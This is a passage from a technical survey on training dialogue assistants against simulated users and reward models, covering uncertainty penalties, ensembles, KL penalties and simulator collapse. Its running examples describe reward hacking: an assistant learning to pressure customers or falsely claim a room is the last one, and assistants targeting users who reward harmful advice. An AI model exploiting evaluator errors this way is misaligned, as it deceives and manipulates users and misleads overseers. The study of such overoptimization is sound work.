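Offline methods collect no new real data, so the developer chooses $f$ directly. In MOPO, the method that penalizes uncertainty, Yu and colleagues drew 5% of each batch from the recordings, or about 13 of 256 steps. With the penalty removed, they also compared using 5% real data with using none on twelve robot tasks. Training without real data did better on six tasks, and the difference was within one standard deviation on nine of the twelve.

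Real data may still be useful despite this result. The simulated data already contained much of the same information, because the model had learned from the recordings and the rollouts started from recorded states and lasted at most five steps. The comparison also included no mix with more than 5% real data.

A high real-data fraction can still leave an exploit almost uncorrected. In the booking example, pressing the customer succeeds 85% of the time in simulation but 45% in reality, while asking about constraints succeeds 72% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality. Suppose the old assistant pressed in 1% of the recorded turns and the new one presses in half of its simulated turns. With $f = 0.5$, recorded examples of pressing make up $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ of the batch and simulated ones $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Only about 2% of the examples of pressing are therefore real, even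 though real data makes up half the batch.

If training averages the outcomes for each strategy, pressing appears to succeed 84% of the time and asking 71%. Real data would have to make up about 97% of the mix before asking appeared more successful. A much smaller share would correct the error if the assistant had pressed more often in the recordings.

### COMBO: lowering the value of simulated actions

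In COMBO, Yu and colleagues deal with this problem without measuring uncertainty. They train the value network $Q$ to minimize

$$\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{batch}}\left[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\right]$$

The first part, weighted by $\beta$, lowers the values of actions in simulated rollouts and raises the values of recorded actions. The second part keeps $Q$ close to the usual estimate $y$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

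Let $d(s,a)$ be how often an action occurs in the recordings and $\rho(s,a)$ how often it occurs in simulation. If the same rollouts serve both parts of the formula, and $Q$ can take a separate value for every state and action, the result of one update is

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \beta\,\frac{\rho(s,a) - d(s,a)}{f\,d(s,a) + (1-f)\,\rho(s,a)}$$

For pressing, the fraction is $(0.5 - 0.01)/0.255$, or about 1.92. For asking, it is $(0.5 - 0.99)/0.745$, or about −0.66. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value of pressing falls from 0.84 to 0.65 and the value of asking rises from 0.71 to 0.77, so training now favours asking. The penalty works even if every simulator in an ensemble overrates pressing by the same amount, because it depends on how often an action occurs, not on whether the simulators disagree. The penalty shrinks as the assistant presses less.

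The disadvantage is that COMBO penalizes rare actions whether they are good or bad. Suppose that instead of pressing, the new assistant suggests a cheaper hotel equally often, which is also rare in the recordings. The simulator correctly predicts that the suggestion succeeds 80% of the time. The suggestion still receives the same penalty as pressing, so its value falls to 0.61 and the assistant learns to avoid it.

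COMBO nevertheless handled some unfamiliar robot tasks well. In one, a robot arm had to close a door after learning from data recorded for the task of opening it. COMBO succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 65.8% for MOPO and 42.9% for MOReL, which ends rollouts at uncertain steps. A simpler combination, which used simulated data but lowered values only for unfamiliar actions in recorded states, succeeded 62.7% of the time. COMBO also lowers values in states the model generates, and this difference therefore seems to matter.

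Yu and colleagues considered only two fractions of real data, 50% and 80%, and report scores for both on two tasks. The hopper scored 97.2 with 50% and 93.8 with 80%, while the walker scored 70.9 with 50% and 81.9 with 80%. They chose the fraction without trials in the real environment, by picking the one that gave simulated actions the lowest values relative to recorded ones. This method picked the better fraction on both tasks. They didn't test MOPO's 5%, so the results don't show that either fraction is better than that.

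Their theory explains why the best fraction varies. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the trained policy can be worse than the recorded one by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[f\,E_{\text{data}} + (1-f)\,E_{\text{model}}\right] - \frac{\beta C}{1-\gamma}$$

$E_{\text{data}}$ is the error from having too few recordings of the situations the new policy reaches, and $E_{\text{model}}$ is the model's error. $C$ is a positive number that reflects how much more the penalty lowers the new policy's value than the old one's. A higher $f$ is better when there are more recordings and the model is less accurate.

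For an assistant, both errors can be large at once. If the recordings contain no customer reactions to a false claim, the simulator has had no examples of them to learn from. Changing $f$ then only shifts weight from one unreliable source to another.

### Real and simulated data for language model agents

Recent experiments with language models mostly simulate websites and other software, not people. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) compared agents that trained on 80,000 real steps, agents that trained only in simulation, and agents that trained in simulation first and then on 5,000 real steps. A step is a single action and its result, and a task takes about ten. The table gives the average success rate of three language models trained with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task:

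| Benchmark | 80,000 real steps | Simulation only | Simulation, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 64.4% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 72.0% | 66.5% | 74.4% |
| WebArena (websites) | 6.5% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The last method beat training on 80,000 real steps in 15 of 18 comparisons, including those with a second learning algorithm. This fits the dialogue experiments, in which simulation helped most at the start and real experience mattered more later. "Simulation only" training still depends on real data, because the simulator learned from recorded attempts. Real training may have done so poorly on WebArena because the real websites are hard to reset and slow to train on.

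*From Word to World* (2025) fine-tuned agents to imitate successful attempts instead of using reinforcement learning. It compared training on 1,000 real attempts, 1,000 simulated ones, 500 of each, and 1,000 of each. On a set of science tasks, the simulated attempts worked as well as the real ones, and 1,000 of each worked best. That mixture had twice as much data as the others, so its advantage doesn't show that a 1:1 ratio is best.

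*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) likewise found that training on simulated attempts worked as well as training on the same number of real ones on two benchmarks. Simulated attempts worked better than real ones on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. But a language model also plays the customer in that test, so the result may not hold for real customers.

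The best share of simulated data can also depend on model size. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) mixed real and synthetic documents in the initial training of language models. The best synthetic share was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion. For the larger model, 25% was the highest share tested, so the best share could be higher. Unlike users, documents don't react to the model, so these percentages can't be applied to simulated conversations.

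### Can the learning method use old conversations?

The assistants in the Deep Dyna-Q experiments and the robots in the offline experiments learned with methods that can reuse old data. These methods update the value of an action from what happened next, whichever policy chose it, so a developer can put recordings from an old assistant directly into the batch.

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses replies that the current assistant has just generated, rather than recorded ones. Recorded replies came from another assistant, so learning from them requires a correction. Each reply is usually weighted by its probability under the new assistant divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio becomes extreme for long replies. If the new assistant gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% lower than the old one did, the ratio is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, and the recorded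 reply has almost no influence.

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mixes a small share of recorded expert attempts with simulated ones to train web agents. It takes the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, which would be 0.95 in this example, and compares the agent with its own previous version rather than with the expert who made the recording. This keeps the recordings in use but no longer corrects for the possibility that the agent would never have acted as the expert did. The paper reports improvements on two web benchmarks.

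New conversations with real users avoid this mismatch because the current assistant writes the replies. But a real user answers only one reply at each point, so the developer can't compare how the same person would have reacted to several. Old recordings can still supply the opening of a branched rollout or data for training the simulator. They can also supply complete histories for which the current assistant writes a new reply, as Suh and colleagues did when they tried training without a simulator.

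## Does evidence from simulated robots carry over to conversation?

The evidence carries over only partly. A policy can exploit a wrong model of a customer for the same reason it can exploit a wrong model of a robot, and some remedies are simpler for conversations because they are short. The uncertainty penalty carries over least well. The uncertainty in a simulator's prediction of a customer's reaction is hard to measure, and related language models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

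### Where conversation differs from the robot tasks

Five differences affect the remedies, and most of them make the remedies harder to use:

| In conversation | Uncertainty penalty | Short rollouts | Mixing in real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text instead of numbers | Harder | Little change | Harder |
| Users who vary | Harder | Slightly harder | Harder |
| Judged reward | Harder | Harder | Slightly harder |
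| About five turns, not up to 1,000 steps | Easier | Easier | Little change |
| Hidden intentions | Harder | Harder | Harder |

A robot's state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, so the distance between two predictions is easy to calculate and usually meaningful. Distance between messages is harder to measure, because two messages can share no words and mean the same thing, or differ only by a "not" and mean the opposite. Branching is no harder with text, since the developer only has to cut a transcript. Mixing is harder because most training methods for language models can't easily reuse an earlier assistant's replies.

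In the usual robot benchmarks, each step has only one possible outcome, so one recording captures it, but a customer could react to the same offer in many ways. If half of all customers accept an offer, an acceptance rate estimated from 100 recorded reactions still has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Real data therefore corrects a simulator slowly, and each branch needs several simulated continuations. A simulator's confidence also doesn't show that it is accurate. Suh and colleagues describe prompted simulators as nearly deterministic and real users as highly random.

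A robot benchmark calculates its reward with a fixed formula, such as forward speed minus effort. In open-ended conversation, a language model usually judges the result, and penalizing the simulator's errors doesn't correct the judge's errors. Data from real conversations doesn't correct them either, unless it includes users' ratings. After a short rollout, the judge must also predict how the conversation would have ended.

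Conversations are short, which gives errors less time to build up, often lets the developer simulate to the end, and shrinks the penalty that the theory requires. If the only reward is a final score between 0 and 1, one wrong prediction can change the expected score by at most half the $\ell_1$ distance between the predicted and real reactions. MOPO's guarantee then holds with a penalty weight $\lambda$ of 0.5, compared with 99 in the robot example. But the simulator and real users may word their messages so differently that the distance is close to its maximum of 2, even when they mean the same things. The penalty would then be close to 1 per turn, enough to cancel the whole score. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the developer can measure differences in meaning.

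When a rollout branches from a recorded conversation, the simulator needs the customer's intent, which is hidden. Suh and colleagues used a language model to summarize the intent from the complete conversation, so the summary can reflect later events, as can the labels that Tennenholtz and colleagues criticize. If a customer asked for a hotel in Leeds but settled for Bradford, the summary may be "wants a hotel in Bradford", which wasn't the customer's aim at the start.

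Recommender systems are an intermediate case between simulated robots and conversation. Shoppers vary and their intentions are hidden, but each reaction comes from a short list, such as clicking, buying or leaving. That makes predictions easy to compare, and no judge is needed to score a purchase. In the 2018 Virtual Taobao project, researchers trained simulated shoppers on hundreds of millions of customer records from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, then used them to train a product-search policy. With real shoppers, this policy did better than policies trained by ordinary supervised learning. To reduce overfitting to the simulator, the researchers discouraged unusually large actions. The project is good evidence that a learned model of users can be used to train a useful policy, but it did not test a penalty for uncertainty.

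### How unsure is a simulator about the next message?

The simplest measure uses token probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the developer can calculate how unpredictable its next message is. Entropy expresses this in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss. If every message has one meaning, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{message}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

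Suppose a simulated customer accepts 85% of the time when the booking assistant presses, and has 1,000 equally likely ways to word each answer. The choice between yes and no contributes 0.61 bits of entropy and the wording contributes 9.97, so about 94% of the entropy comes from the wording rather than the outcome. Doubling the number of wordings would add one bit. Switching from pressing to asking, which the simulated customer accepts 72% of the time, would add only 0.25.

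Real messages are even more varied than this. Suh and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator had a perplexity of 4.22 on users' real messages, roughly equivalent to choosing each token from four equally likely options. At that rate, the simulator would assign a typical 20-token message a probability of about one in three trillion.

Low probability can even be a sign that a message is realistic. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua measured the probabilities that the model Qwen3-8B assigned to various replies to Reddit posts. Replies by GPT-4o-mini were about as probable as Qwen3-8B's own, while people's replies were less probable and varied much more in probability. Some people mocked the post, but the language models hardly ever did. A penalty on improbable messages would therefore steer the assistant towards conversations in which the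 user sounds like a language model.

A better measure compares meanings. The developer samples several replies from each simulator and has a classifier sort them into categories such as accepting, refusing and leaving. Let $p_k$ be simulator $k$'s distribution over these categories and $\bar p$ the average over all $K$ simulators. Their disagreement is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

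Subtracting the second term removes the randomness that each simulator predicts in customers' behavior and leaves the disagreement between simulators. In the earlier booking example, the five simulators' acceptance rates ranged from 60% to 98% for pressing and from 70% to 74% for asking. The disagreement is 0.100 bits for pressing and 0.0007 bits for asking, so this measure separates the two strategies well.

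It needs many samples, though. With 20 replies per simulator, sampling error would raise the apparent standard deviation of the acceptance rates from 0.014 to about 0.09 for asking, and from 0.136 to about 0.15 for pressing. A penalty with $\lambda = 2$ would then no longer reliably identify the better strategy. To reduce the sampling error for asking to the size of the true standard deviation, the developer would need about 1,000 replies from each simulator at every point where they apply the penalty.

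The third option is to let each simulator finish the conversation and compare the final scores. This ignores differences in wording and needs no categories. Five-turn conversations are short enough to make this practical, although running 32 conversations with each of five simulators takes 160 conversations per task instead of 32. Simulators that rate each reply, like the one by Naous and colleagues, may offer a shortcut, because the developer can compare their ratings directly. Any mistakes in the scoring affect both methods.

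None of these measures should penalize the assistant for uncertainty about what the customer wants. "What matters most to you in a hotel?" is worth asking because customers want different things, which also makes their answers hard to predict. A penalty on unpredictable replies would discourage such questions. Some older dialogue systems gave the policy information about this kind of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy* (2021), policies that could see how confident the system was about the user's goal did better with simulated users than policies that couldn't. *ConvLab-3* (2022), a toolkit for building dialogue systems, reports that a policy with such information asked users for details significantly more often.

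### When every simulator makes the same mistake

As the earlier booking calculation showed, a penalty on disagreement does not correct any error that all the simulators share. In the extreme case, all five come from one base model and all score pressing at 0.85. Because they don't disagree, pressing keeps that score at every $\lambda$. Their scores for asking still differ slightly, so asking's penalized score falls a little as $\lambda$ grows and pressing's lead widens.

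Simulators built from language models are more likely to share errors than simulators of robots. The networks in MOPO's ensemble start from different random values and are trained only on the recordings. Simulators fine-tuned from one language model share all of its earlier training and differ only in the short fine-tuning stage. Where the recorded conversations contain no reactions to a false claim about the last room, all five rely on the same tendencies from that earlier training, probably including the agreeableness that Wang and colleagues describe.

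### What reward-model ensembles showed in 2023 and 2024

The closest tests in language involve reward models, which score replies. A reward model learns from people's choices between replies to predict how much they would like a new one. An assistant trained to raise this score can exploit the model's errors, and researchers call the resulting drop in real quality overoptimization. An ensemble of reward models avoids the problem of comparing differently worded replies, because each model produces a single number.

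In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people to supply preferences. In some experiments, they deliberately reversed a quarter of those preferences. They trained five much smaller models on the preferences, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer. They then combined the five models' scores in three ways: the average, the lowest, and the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

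In one test, the assistant wrote up to 12,500 replies to each prompt and the ensemble picked the best. Compared with a single small reward model, the ensembles improved the large model's final score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the other two methods did not. With reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked, unlike in the robot experiments.

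However, the set-up favoured ensembles because random label errors can affect each small model differently, so disagreement between the models can reveal them. Coste and colleagues note that taking the lowest score protects the assistant only if at least one member doesn't overestimate the reward. Their comparison is also relevant to Suh and colleagues' training, which averages two judges' scores. If one judge gives a bad conversation 9 and the other gives it 3, the average is 6, and the assistant still gains from exploiting one judge's error.

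Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, which used real human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed much more on replies from an assistant trained using one of them, especially when the reward models came from different pretrained models.

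That made ensembles of five separately pretrained reward models more useful than ensembles of five fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. When the reward models picked the best of several summaries, the separately pretrained ensemble's choices beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time according to a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuned ensemble and 85.3% for a single model.

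Even the separately pretrained reward models rewarded the same tricks. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to write lists in about half of its replies, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed the numbers. The ensemble rewarded each trick, as its members did. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An assistant's replies move into that region as it is trained.

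In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an ensemble by attaching five small sets of extra weights to one language model and training these sets to differ from each other. When the sets were not trained to differ, their disagreement rose so early in the assistant's training that it could hardly be used to distinguish good replies from overoptimized ones. When they were, a MOPO-style penalty on the standard deviation of their scores eliminated overoptimization in summarization, again according to a larger reward model. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can also discourage good replies that are slightly unusual.

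Later work has explored alternatives that take less compute to run. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model, and *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that merge several models into one. However, a single model can still have a systematic bias.

Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority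 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports confident errors shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models, but it had only 12 such cases and the result was not statistically significant.

These are multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not be the same for predictions about customers. But Wu and Khatua found that one company's model can easily predict the replies of another company's model, which suggests that the problem extends to simulated users.

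### Keeping the assistant near its starting model

Developers more often use a different safeguard, the KL penalty. It subtracts an amount for every departure from the starting model $\pi_0$, so training maximizes

$$\hat{J}(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi_0(a \mid o)}\right]$$

The expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models choose replies with the same probabilities. For a single reply with reward $r(o,a)$, the best policy has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives:

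$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a \mid o)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(o,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The booking assistant initially presses 10% of the time, and the simulator scores pressing at 0.85 and asking at 0.72. If these are its only choices, the best policy presses 18% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$, 60% with $\beta = 0.05$ and 99% with $\beta = 0.02$. The formula doesn't depend on whether the simulator is right, so the penalty would slow a real improvement with the same 0.13 advantage just as much.

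A KL penalty does protect against replies that the starting model would hardly ever write. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained chatbots on 14,232 recorded exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier bots, without a user simulator. The reward combined signs of enjoyment, such as cheerful replies and laughter, with a bonus for asking questions. Without the penalty, a bot learned to ask a question in every message and always use the maximum of 30 tokens, producing lines like "where did you say to me?"

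Ninety people then chatted with the bots and rated them on five seven-point scales. The three versions with a KL penalty had average totals between 13.98 and 14.67, compared with 11.91 for the bot without one. The penalty had kept their language intact. These three versions drew more positive reactions from people than the starting model did, but their quality ratings were no higher, so training on the reward had added little that people valued.

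Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all the leading language models of the time used the penalty. Suh and colleagues still applied a light version in 2026. When Coste and colleagues relied on the penalty alone, it had to be 20 times as large to stop overoptimization as it did with an ensemble, and the assistant ended up noticeably worse.

One weakness is that the penalty measures how much the text has changed, which has little to do with harm. If the starting model presses in 1% of conversations, a policy that always presses has a penalty of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. With $\beta = 0.02$, this lowers the score by 0.09, less than the 0.13 that pressing gains in simulation. A harmless change of style that makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely has a penalty of 9.8, more than twice as large.

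The penalty also keeps the assistant close to the wrong replies if the starting model's replies differ from those in the recordings. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from people's reactions to OpenAI's models, but their assistant started from Qwen. Staying near Qwen therefore keeps the assistant close to the simulator's training data only to the extent that Qwen's replies resemble those in the recordings. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same point about reward models. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty can turn into a small bonus when the assistant writes a bad reply that training has made less likely than it was at the start, because the logarithm for that reply is negative. The problem is worse if the reward model also overrates the reply.

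Cohen and colleagues have a more fundamental objection. The starting model usually imitates people, and in a situation unlike any in its training data, a good imitator has to give some probability to actions that people would never take. A policy trained for reward can choose those actions without diverging much from the imitator. For example, a clerk may never lie about the last room, while a model that imitates the clerk does so 1% of the time. An assistant that copies this model perfectly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite one from the clerk.

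Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealized imitator, a policy can come close to the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator once something new and simple to describe has happened. More training data reduces this problem extremely slowly, because simple new situations keep occurring. They say that current systems are too weak to show the full effect, although a language model they trained exploited its starting model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They suggest imitating people with a model that asks for help when it is unsure, but no practical version exists yet.

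### Has anyone tested the penalty on simulated users?

A direct test of an uncertainty penalty on a learned language user simulator is hard to find. Suh and colleagues propose uncertainty-aware simulators as one way to handle distribution shift, but they haven't tested one.

Two experiments without simulated users come close to testing this. Jaques and colleagues also trained a bot that was pessimistic about uncertain rewards. They ran its value network several times with random parts switched off, a technique called dropout, and used the lowest estimate. On its own this didn't help: people gave the bot an average total of 11.07, against 11.91 without the pessimism, a difference well within the margin of error. Lubis and colleagues used the same technique in the critic that trained LAVA+PLAS. That system did about as well with people as the original LAVA, but the two differ in several other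 ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pessimism.

Both experiments penalize uncertainty about future reward, and neither tests whether a model has predicted the user's reaction correctly. As a first test, a developer could compare the simulators' predictions with people's reactions to replies that earned high rewards in simulation, without training an assistant with a penalty. The developer would check whether the simulators disagree most where they are most wrong, as Lu and colleagues did for robot policies that exploited model errors. If they don't, no choice of $\lambda$ would make their disagreement a useful penalty.

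## Does training against many simulated users help?

Training against several simulated users helps when they differ in the ways that real users differ. A trick that works on only one simulator then earns less reward, because the assistant must also succeed with the others. But instructing a language model to play ten personas often adds little realistic variety, and simulators trained together with the assistant can develop behaviors that real users don't show.

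### A trick has to work on most of them

Suppose the booking assistant trains with five simulators, each in a fifth of its conversations. Asking about constraints succeeds 72% of the time with all five. Pressing succeeds 85% of the time with simulators whose customers give in easily and 45% with the rest. If $q$ is the share of simulators whose customers give in easily, pressing succeeds on average at a rate of

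$$0.85\,q + 0.45\,(1-q)$$

This exceeds 0.72 only if $q$ is above 0.675. If one of five simulators is like this, pressing averages 53%, so the assistant learns to ask. If four are, pressing averages 77%, and the assistant learns to press instead.

An uncertainty penalty also needs several simulators, but it subtracts their disagreement from the reward. Training across simulators uses only the average, so it is less likely to rule out good strategies that rarely appear in the recordings. In the earlier example, the five estimates for suggesting a cheaper hotel averaged 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.141. If pressing weren't an option, an assistant trained on the average would correctly learn to suggest the cheaper hotel rather than ask. With a penalty, it would learn to ask instead once $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.63. But the average offers less protection against simulator errors. Pressing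 averaged 0.85 in the same example, so only the penalty could stop the assistant from learning it.

The assistant might also learn to tell the simulators apart. If it recognizes the one simulator in five that gives in, perhaps by its phrasing, it can press that one and ask the others. Its average success rate is then 74.6%, higher than if it asked them all. The assistants that Williams and colleagues trained similarly singled out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful advice.

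### A different model at every step

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, applied the idea to simulated robots. When they trained policies in a single learned model, performance was highly unstable, because the policies moved into regions where the model had too little data. Stopping training early helped only partly, since the check relied on the same model and its consistent mistakes. Their method, ME-TRPO, repeats this loop:

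1. Act in the real environment with the current policy and add the results to the data.
2. Train $K$ models on all the data. They differ only in their starting weights and in the order in which they receive the data.
3. Let the policy act in simulation, with a randomly chosen model predicting each step, and update the policy on the results.
4. After every five updates, test the policy in each model separately. Once too few models show an improvement, allow a few more updates in case it recovers, then return to step 1.

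The test in step 4 calculates the share of models in which the new policy beats the old one:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{J}_k(\pi_{\text{new}}) > \hat{J}_k(\pi_{\text{old}})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Kurutach and colleagues set the threshold at 70%.

Because the model can change at every step, the policy can't easily learn to exploit the errors of any single model. On standard robot tasks, ME-TRPO performed as well as the leading model-free methods while using about a hundredth of the real data. Some of that success must come from step 1, which helps correct the models' errors, as in MBPO.

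The stopping rule doesn't catch a trick that works in most of the simulators. In the penalty example, pressing scored higher than asking in four of the five. As the assistant shifts from asking to pressing, its score therefore rises in 80% of the simulators, and training continues.

How much a larger ensemble helps depends on how independent the errors are. If each simulator's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and any two simulators' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

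$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

In the earlier example of a hundred strategies that all succeed 60% of the time with real users, $\sigma$ was 5 points. The table shows how successful the best-looking strategy appears, on average, with more simulators:

| Simulators | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 65.6% | 69.7% |
| 20 | 62.8% | 69.1% |

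Related language models tend to share errors, so going from five similar simulators to twenty may help very little. Adding one simulator of a different kind could help more.

### When one reaction dominates

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test with language models in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*. They argue that a language model playing the user is mode-collapsed, meaning it keeps giving its most typical kind of response where people would vary. An assistant trained with it learns narrow strategies that suit that response but work poorly with unfamiliar simulators and real people. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues call this simulator collapse and support their argument with a formal analysis.

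Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people whose preferences developers use to train language models. These raters tend to favour familiar text. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how training can amplify such a preference. Suppose the raters' reward for a reply is its true quality $r$ plus $\alpha \log \pi_0(a \mid o)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\alpha$ measures how much they like familiar text. The best policy is then

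$$\pi^*(a \mid o) \propto \pi_0(a \mid o)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(o,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The exponent shifts probability toward the replies that were already most likely. Suppose a potential donor is asked to support a charity, and the starting model gives a 50% chance to a warm reply, 30% to a request for evidence and 20% to a change of subject. If all three replies are equally good and $\alpha = 2\beta$, the exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%.

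This can be enough to make training select the worse strategy. Suppose a moving story persuades 80% of warm donors and 20% of the others, while first asking donors what matters to them persuades 60% of both groups. If half of real donors are warm, the story succeeds with 50% of them, so asking is better. In simulation, where 78% are warm, the story succeeds 67% of the time, so training selects it. The same happens whenever more than two-thirds of simulated donors are warm, even if each one reacts exactly as a real donor of that kind would. The simulator's only error here is in how often each kind of donor appears, which makes exploitation hard to separate from narrow practice.

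### Verbalized Sampling and Co-Training

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, Verbalized Sampling, requires no further training of the simulator. The developer asks the model for several possible responses with a probability for each, then draws one from the list. For the charity, the developer might ask for five things the donor could say next. The list could include "How much of this goes on salaries?" with a probability of 15%, although the model would rarely write that if asked for a single reply. The probabilities are the model's estimates of what people would say, so they can be wrong.

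The second remedy, Co-Training, trains a population of simulators alongside the assistant, which keeps the assistant from adapting to one simulator's dominant response. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) describes earlier work that also trained both sides together. Researchers first fitted a dialogue system and a simulator to recorded conversations, then improved both with reinforcement learning.

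The experiments used three benchmarks: Persuasion for Good, where the assistant asks people to donate to charity; the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench; and CooperBench, which tests cooperation on programming tasks. Compared with training on a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised success in held-out tests by up to 9%, and Co-Training by up to 14%. A study with people found a similar gain. Assistants trained with many simulators also kept a wider range of strategies than those trained with one.

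The human result makes this stronger evidence for varying the training users than a comparison between simulators alone would be. But the difference between 9% and 14% doesn't by itself show that more simulators are better, because Co-Training also lets the simulators learn, and either change could explain its lead.

A single frozen simulator can also produce varied users. Phan and colleagues taught a simulator with only 9 billion parameters to imitate real users' awkward habits, and agents trained with it did better with unfamiliar user models than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator. The range of behaviour therefore seems to matter more than the number of simulator models.

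### Ten personas that behave alike

The easiest way to add variety is to describe different people, or personas, in the simulator's prompt. In Suh and colleagues' work, personas improved the trained assistant somewhat, but less than fine-tuning the simulator did. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) helps explain why personas can help less than hoped.

The researchers turned each conversation into 19 numbers that describe the user's behaviour, such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. Each conversation is then a point in a 19-dimensional space. To calculate coverage, they took the average distance from each real user to the nearest simulated one and added the average distance from each simulated user to the nearest real one. If this sum is $e$, and $d$ is the average distance between two real users, coverage is

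$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{e}{2d}\right)$$

A score of 1 means that the two sets of points coincide. Small groups of real users score below 1, because a few people can't represent everyone:

| Users | Retail | Airline and retail | Programming | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no persona | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Ten personas from one prompt | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Ten evolved personas | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
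| Real | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Personas created with simple prompts helped in customer service, had no effect in general chat and lowered coverage in programming. Coverage also falls when personas differ from one another in ways that people don't, so low coverage doesn't prove that the personas behaved alike.

Other research does suggest that language models produce similar dialogue. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reviews studies in which models trained to follow instructions kept using the same assistant-like language. One of these studies linked this language to a pattern in the models' internal activity that persisted when the prompt assigned a persona. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Evans, 2026) reports that language models talking to each other converge on the same meanings even while their wording varies.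 Thirteen attempted fixes, including different prompts and different mixtures of models, didn't reliably restore variety in meaning. Those exchanges ran for 200 to 1,000 rounds, so the effect may be weaker in a five-turn conversation.

The evolved personas in the table came from a search in which a language model repeatedly edited a program that writes personas. The search favoured versions whose simulated users looked human to a classifier and covered more of the real users' behaviour. The starting program used general labels such as "terse", while successful versions gave concrete instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering one question at a time. People who read the conversations judged the evolved simulated users human 80.4% of the time, about as often as real users (80.0%) and far more often than the default simulator's users (46.5%).

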